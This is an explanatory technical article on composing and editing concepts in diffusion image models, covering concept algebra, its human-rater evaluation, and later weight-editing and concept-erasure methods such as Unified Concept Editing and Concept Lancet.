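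The guarantee extends to orthogonal transformations because this noise has the same distribution in every direction, but other transformations can change the noise. Bradley and colleagues checked this on artificial data with four numbers per example, using exact scores. Ordinary generation worked when the groups were separate numbers and when they were rotated, but failed after a transformation that was not orthogonal. A method that sampled directly from the noise-free distribution still worked there, so the sum of the clean scores was correct and the path through the noisy versions caused the failure.

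Their test with coloured objects fits this explanation. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in the blue channel, which is the amount of blue in each pixel. The colours that combined well with yellow (blue, cyan and magenta) have blue values like the background's, so they change different channels from yellow. The colours that didn't combine well with yellow also change the blue channel, and more elaborate sampling methods failed to combine them too.

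*CFGComposer* (2026), which generates human movement from text and sound, gives a formula for the interaction term that a sum of scores leaves out at each noise level. This term is zero if the conditions are independent given the noisy example.

In principle, a network could avoid the problem by learning a set of features in which the concepts stay separate. Bradley notes that the network would need a different set for each noise level, and that it is unclear whether networks can learn this. However, Bradley also proved that when groups of pixels are only nearly independent, adding noise brings them closer to independence. This could help a model determine the overall composition early in generation, when the noise is strongest.

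The error from noise can be large even in simple cases. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of two bell curves centred on 0. If their variances are 0.1 and 10, the average of the clean scores is the score of a bell curve with a variance of about 0.2, but averaging the noisy scores at each step produces a variance of 1.

They also tested the effect of inaccurate scores. In one test the parts were separate, so noise caused no error, but the target combination was rare in the training data. The generated examples were a distance of 0.11 from the target distribution with exact scores, and 0.39 with scores that a network had learned from 10,000 examples. Concept algebra may have this problem too, because it computes the score for "a man" on a half-finished picture that a different prompt produced.

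Soiffer and colleagues then trained a model on pictures of rooms and added scores to combine a couch with a second object. The model generally combined a couch and a painting well, since they usually occupy different parts of the picture, when the training data contained enough rooms with both, though it sometimes left one out. It often failed to draw both a couch and a coffee table, which take up the same floor space, and many of these pictures were warped. Correcting for the error from noise fixed most of these failures. When rooms with both objects were rare in training, the correction no longer helped, and the couch and table never appeared together.

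## How well does it work, and what do later methods do instead?

Wang and colleagues tested concept algebra with human raters. They combined seven subjects with seven styles that rarely occur together in training pictures, such as a nuclear power plant in Baroque painting or a jazz concert in Gothic stained glass. For each of the 49 pairs, they generated pictures in three ways. Direct prompting put the subject and style in one prompt. Concept composition added the score for the style to the score for the subject. Concept algebra started from the subject alone and edited the style.

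Ten raters saw the results in random order, next to reference pictures for the subject and the style, and ranked them by how well they matched both. They could also reject all three.

| Raters' choice | Average share | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concept algebra | 0.476 | 0.023 |
| Concept composition | 0.164 | 0.017 |
| Direct prompting | 0.162 | 0.017 |
| All bad | 0.198 | 0.018 |

When raters did prefer one of the methods, they chose concept algebra about 59% of the time, against 33% for a random choice.

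The standard errors are probably too small. They match what 490 independent judgements would give, but the ten raters judged the same 49 sets of pictures, and people looking at the same pictures tend to agree. If all ten had always agreed, there would be only 49 independent judgements, and the standard error of concept algebra's 0.31 lead over concept composition would be about 0.11. The lead would still be nearly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

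The design of the study raises more serious doubts. Wang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, so the shares provide little evidence about ordinary requests, which direct prompting may handle well. They also added a step that isn't part of the theory, using the original prompt unedited for the first 20% of the steps to preserve the content. A picture's layout forms early, so this alone would help keep a power plant recognisable.

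Wang and colleagues report no such step for the other two methods. Direct prompting could also start with "a nuclear power plant" and add the style after 20% of the steps. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the projection.

The study also bears on whether 28 spanning prompts can cover styles that are not among them. Wang and colleagues say they implemented the edits as they did for the mathematician, where their list of styles includes Baroque and Pop Art but not stained glass or botanical illustration. They report only averages, without a breakdown by style that could show whether the unlisted styles did worse.

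### What the demonstrations test

The rest of the evidence in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* consists of selected pictures, with no success rates.

The simplest demonstration changes a dog into a cat in images generated from prompts such as "a black dog sitting on the beach". It tests whether a concept with two values has a subspace. With two spanning prompts, the edit changes the score along a single line at each step, in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and this was enough to change the animal. Wang and colleagues say they selected the prompts at random but don't report how often the edit failed.

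The mathematician edit tests whether concept algebra can leave a concept unspecified. With "a person" as the new prompt, the edited pictures show both men and women, as the theory predicts for a mixture. Wang and colleagues don't report the proportions.

The vector inserted into a concept's subspace need not match any prompt. For "a portrait of a nurse", the researchers averaged the scores for "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" and inserted the average into the subspace for sex. The pictures showed androgynous nurses, which fits the earlier contrast between averaging scores and mixing concept values. This suggests that points between the two prompts in the subspace are also meaningful.

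Wang and colleagues compared concept algebra with negative prompting on "a portrait of a king". Using "male" as a negative prompt changed other features but left the king male, while concept algebra with "female" as the new prompt made the king female. The comparison is uneven because negative prompting was given only the value to avoid, while concept algebra was given the value to produce. They also tried negative prompting restricted to the subspace, which is a closer test of what the projection adds.

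The last demonstration puts a particular toy in front of the Eiffel Tower. It starts with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a diffusion model on a few photographs so that a made-up word stands for the object in them. Wang and colleagues deliberately trained the model for too long, so it learned the toy together with its surroundings and tended to add carpet to the Eiffel Tower picture.

They then used the mask variant of concept algebra. The difference between the scores for "a toy" and "a soccer ball" gave a mask showing where the subject was. Inside the mask, the program used the fine-tuned model's score for the toy. Outside it, the program used the original model's score for "a toy in front of the Eiffel Tower". For the last 6% of the steps, it used only the fine-tuned model's score, to make the toy look right.

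This shows that a mask can separate an object from its background, even when the scores come from two models. It is weak evidence for concept subspaces in general, because the toy and the background occupy different parts of the picture.

### An outside test on professions

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, tested concept algebra as a way to even out the numbers of men and women in pictures of professions. They generated 250 pictures per profession and classified the people in them with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Their measure is

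Δ = |p − 0.5| / 0.5

where p is the share of one sex. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the same sex. The table gives the averages and five of the 36 professions. TIME is an earlier method that edits a model's weights.

| Profession | Stable Diffusion | Concept algebra | TIME | Unified Concept Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Nurse | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
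| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Driver | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Supervisor | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

A Δ of 0.67 means that one sex makes up about 84% of the pictures. At 0.43 the figure is about 72%, and at 0.22 it is 61%. Concept algebra reduced the imbalance for 29 professions and increased it for seven, five of which were already fairly even. It came closer to an even split than Unified Concept Editing for 13 of the 36 professions.

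Unified Concept Editing gets better averages partly because it generates test pictures, classifies them with CLIP, and adjusts the edit until the ratio is within 5% of the target. The evaluation also uses CLIP to score the final pictures. Concept algebra has no such feedback. Gandikota and colleagues don't give the prompts or settings they used for concept algebra, so the comparison is hard to check.

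The result for nurses is still a problem for concept algebra. Gandikota and colleagues found that "person" alone produced 50 men in 100 pictures, so it should have been a good choice of new prompt. If they used it, the estimated subspace may have missed part of what makes a nurse in these pictures look female. Another possible cause is that the score for a mixture pushes a half-finished picture towards the nearer peak, so if the rest of the prompt has already made the figure look like a woman, the score for "person" will tend to keep it that way.

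### Replacing a concept or erasing it

Concept algebra replaces a concept's value while a picture is being generated, but does not remove the concept from the model. The weights don't change, so anyone who has the model can skip the edit and generate the original style. The method therefore can't keep a published model from drawing in, say, a living artist's style. Deleting the score's component in the concept's subspace would not remove the concept either, because the program would then subtract no noise in those directions and the noise would stay in the picture. To stop specifying a style, a user can take the empty prompt as the new prompt. The picture will still have some style, but the original prompt will no longer determine it.

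Unified Concept Editing changes the weights. It works on the cross-attention layers, where the network combines the prompt with the picture. Each layer multiplies a word's embedding by two matrices. One product, the key, helps determine where in the picture the word acts, and the other, the value, determines what it contributes. For each matrix, the method chooses a new version W that makes this sum as small as possible:

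Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W c′ − W_old c′‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to change. It pulls the output for a concept c, such as an artist's name, towards the old output for a substitute c*, such as "art". The second sum runs over concepts c′ that should stay as they are. A formula gives the best W directly, so the model needs no further training.

Damage from edits to the model's weights accumulates. Gandikota and colleagues could erase the styles of 100 artists with little loss of picture quality, but erasing 500 made the model's pictures worse in general. Concept algebra avoids this problem because each edit affects only the picture being made.

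### Estimating how strong an edit should be

Concept algebra always replaces the whole component in the subspace. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*, edit existing pictures and argue that the right strength varies from one picture to the next. When turning a cat into a dog, for example, too weak an edit leaves traces of the cat, and too strong an edit distorts the rest of the picture. They cite concept algebra as earlier work but do not compare their method with it.

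Concept Lancet uses a vision-language model to list the concepts in the picture, such as "cat", "grass" and "sitting". For each concept, it averages the embeddings of about 30 descriptions written in advance by a language model. It then runs the diffusion model with each average as the prompt, which gives one score vector per concept at the current step. These vectors form the columns of a matrix D, the dictionary.

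The program next expresses the picture's own score v as a combination of the columns. It chooses the coefficients w that minimise

‖v − D w‖² + λ ‖w‖₁

The last term is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, multiplied by a small constant λ. It pushes most coefficients to zero, so that a few concepts account for the score. Whatever they can't account for stays in a remainder, which the edit doesn't touch. Finally, the program replaces the column for "cat" with the one for "dog" and keeps its coefficient:

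v_edit = v + w_cat (d_dog − d_cat)

The coefficient w_cat therefore sets the strength of the edit.

The decomposition also handles directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose the vector for cat is (1, 0), the vector for grass is (0.6, 0.8), and the picture's score is (1.1, 0.8). Projecting the score onto the cat line gives a strength of 1.1, but 0.6 of that comes from the grass. Ignoring the small penalty, the decomposition gives 0.5 for cat and 1 for grass. If the vector for dog is (0, 1), replacing cat with dog gives an edited score of (0.6, 1.3), which is 0.5 times dog plus 1 times grass.

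The split requires the other concepts' directions. Concept Lancet gets them from its list of concepts, so the quality of the list limits the quality of the split.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on PIE-Bench, a collection of editing tasks for existing pictures. The table shows results with InfEdit, an editing program based on a faster model derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Structure distance and LPIPS measure unwanted change over the whole picture, so lower is better. The last column is the CLIP score for how well the edited region matches the requested concept, so higher is better.

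| Edit | Structure distance (× 1,000) | LPIPS (× 1,000) | Match to concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a direction | 27.18 | 136.6 | 22.04 |
| Concept Lancet on text embeddings | 16.21 | 125.9 | 22.12 |
| Concept Lancet on scores | 13.97 | 110.3 | 22.45 |

Working on scores gave the best results in this comparison, mainly because it preserved the picture better. Structure distance fell by almost half, while the match to the concept barely improved. A method that transfers attention maps and uses no concept vectors had an even lower structure distance, 11.02, but its match to the concept was slightly lower, at 22.07.

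Luo and colleagues improved the match from 22.05 to 22.40 on scores by increasing the dictionary from 5 to 30 concepts. In an experiment on text embeddings, they also varied the strength by hand. To make an apple green, the method set the strength to 0.586. The colour was visible at 0.6, a brown patch appeared at 0.9, and at 1.5 the apple had become a distorted object. These examples support their claim that strength matters, although they selected the pictures. The method has trouble moving objects and changing their number.

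### Subspaces in text embeddings and weights

Other methods project vectors that stay the same from step to step. *IP-Composer* (2025) applies almost the same formula as concept algebra to CLIP's embeddings of whole pictures. A language model lists possible variations of a concept, and the singular vectors of their text embeddings define the concept's subspace. IP-Composer then replaces one picture's component in that subspace with another picture's. It needs only one projection per concept.

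Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, use a subspace of the text embeddings to erase a concept. They do not cite concept algebra. To find the subspace, they keep the target concept fixed, for example Van Gogh's style, and vary the objects, whereas concept algebra varies the target concept. They take the leading singular vector u of the embeddings and remove its direction with the projection I − uuᵀ, which they build into the cross-attention weights.

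Words may not capture a style fully, and a prompt for "Starry Night" can bring back Van Gogh's style without naming him. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a made-up word from a reference painting and add further directions from other paintings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the generated pictures' similarity to Van Gogh's work from 0.89 to 0.30. But similarity for other artists also fell, from 0.68 to 0.48, so the removed directions were not specific to Van Gogh.

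The method worked well when prompts used a synonym for an erased object, such as an airplane. CLIP recognised the object in 8% of the resulting pictures, compared with 23% for Unified Concept Editing. However, CLIP also recognised other objects less often, in 91% of pictures compared with 98%.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, rotate the cross-attention weights instead of adding a correction to them. In a small experiment with pictures of cats, halving the weights made little difference, while a small rotation shared by a whole layer changed what the pictures showed. Rotating each neuron's weights separately ruined the pictures. They concluded that the direction of the weights carries the concept, and that the angles between neurons, which a shared rotation preserves, matter for image quality.

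To erase many concepts at once, Sun and colleagues treat them as one subspace instead of matching each concept to its own substitute. They erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 4.3 seconds. A face detector then recognised the erased celebrities in 3.4% of pictures and 100 other celebrities in 94.4%. Matching each concept separately did worse on both measures, at 7.6% and 91.4%. Sun and colleagues also show examples from FLUX.1 dev, a newer model with a different architecture. They did not compare their method with concept algebra.

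The direction for an unwanted concept can also contain features of concepts that should stay. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, address this problem without citing concept algebra. Like concept algebra, their method acts during generation and leaves the weights unchanged, but it edits the values in the cross-attention layers. An earlier method subtracted each value's component along the target's vector t. Upman and colleagues use a different direction,

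d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

where the rows of B are the vectors of M concepts to keep. This reduces the parts of t that lie in directions important to those concepts, and a smaller γ protects them more.

Suppose each vector has two entries, the first for what cartoon characters share and the second for what is peculiar to Snoopy. Snoopy's vector is (1, 1), and each character to keep has the vector (2, 0). Removing the component along (1, 1) from (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), so the character is badly damaged. With γ at 0.5, the new direction is about (0.22, 2), and removing the component along it from (2, 0) leaves about (1.98, −0.22).

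In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new direction erased Snoopy slightly better than the earlier method and changed pictures of Mickey Mouse less. The distance between the Mickey pictures before and after the edit was 4.43, compared with 5.72 for the earlier method. But when Upman and colleagues erased both characters together, Mickey remained more recognisable than with the earlier method. Protecting concepts closely related to Bruce Lee weakened his erasure, because it also protected part of what the method was supposed to remove.
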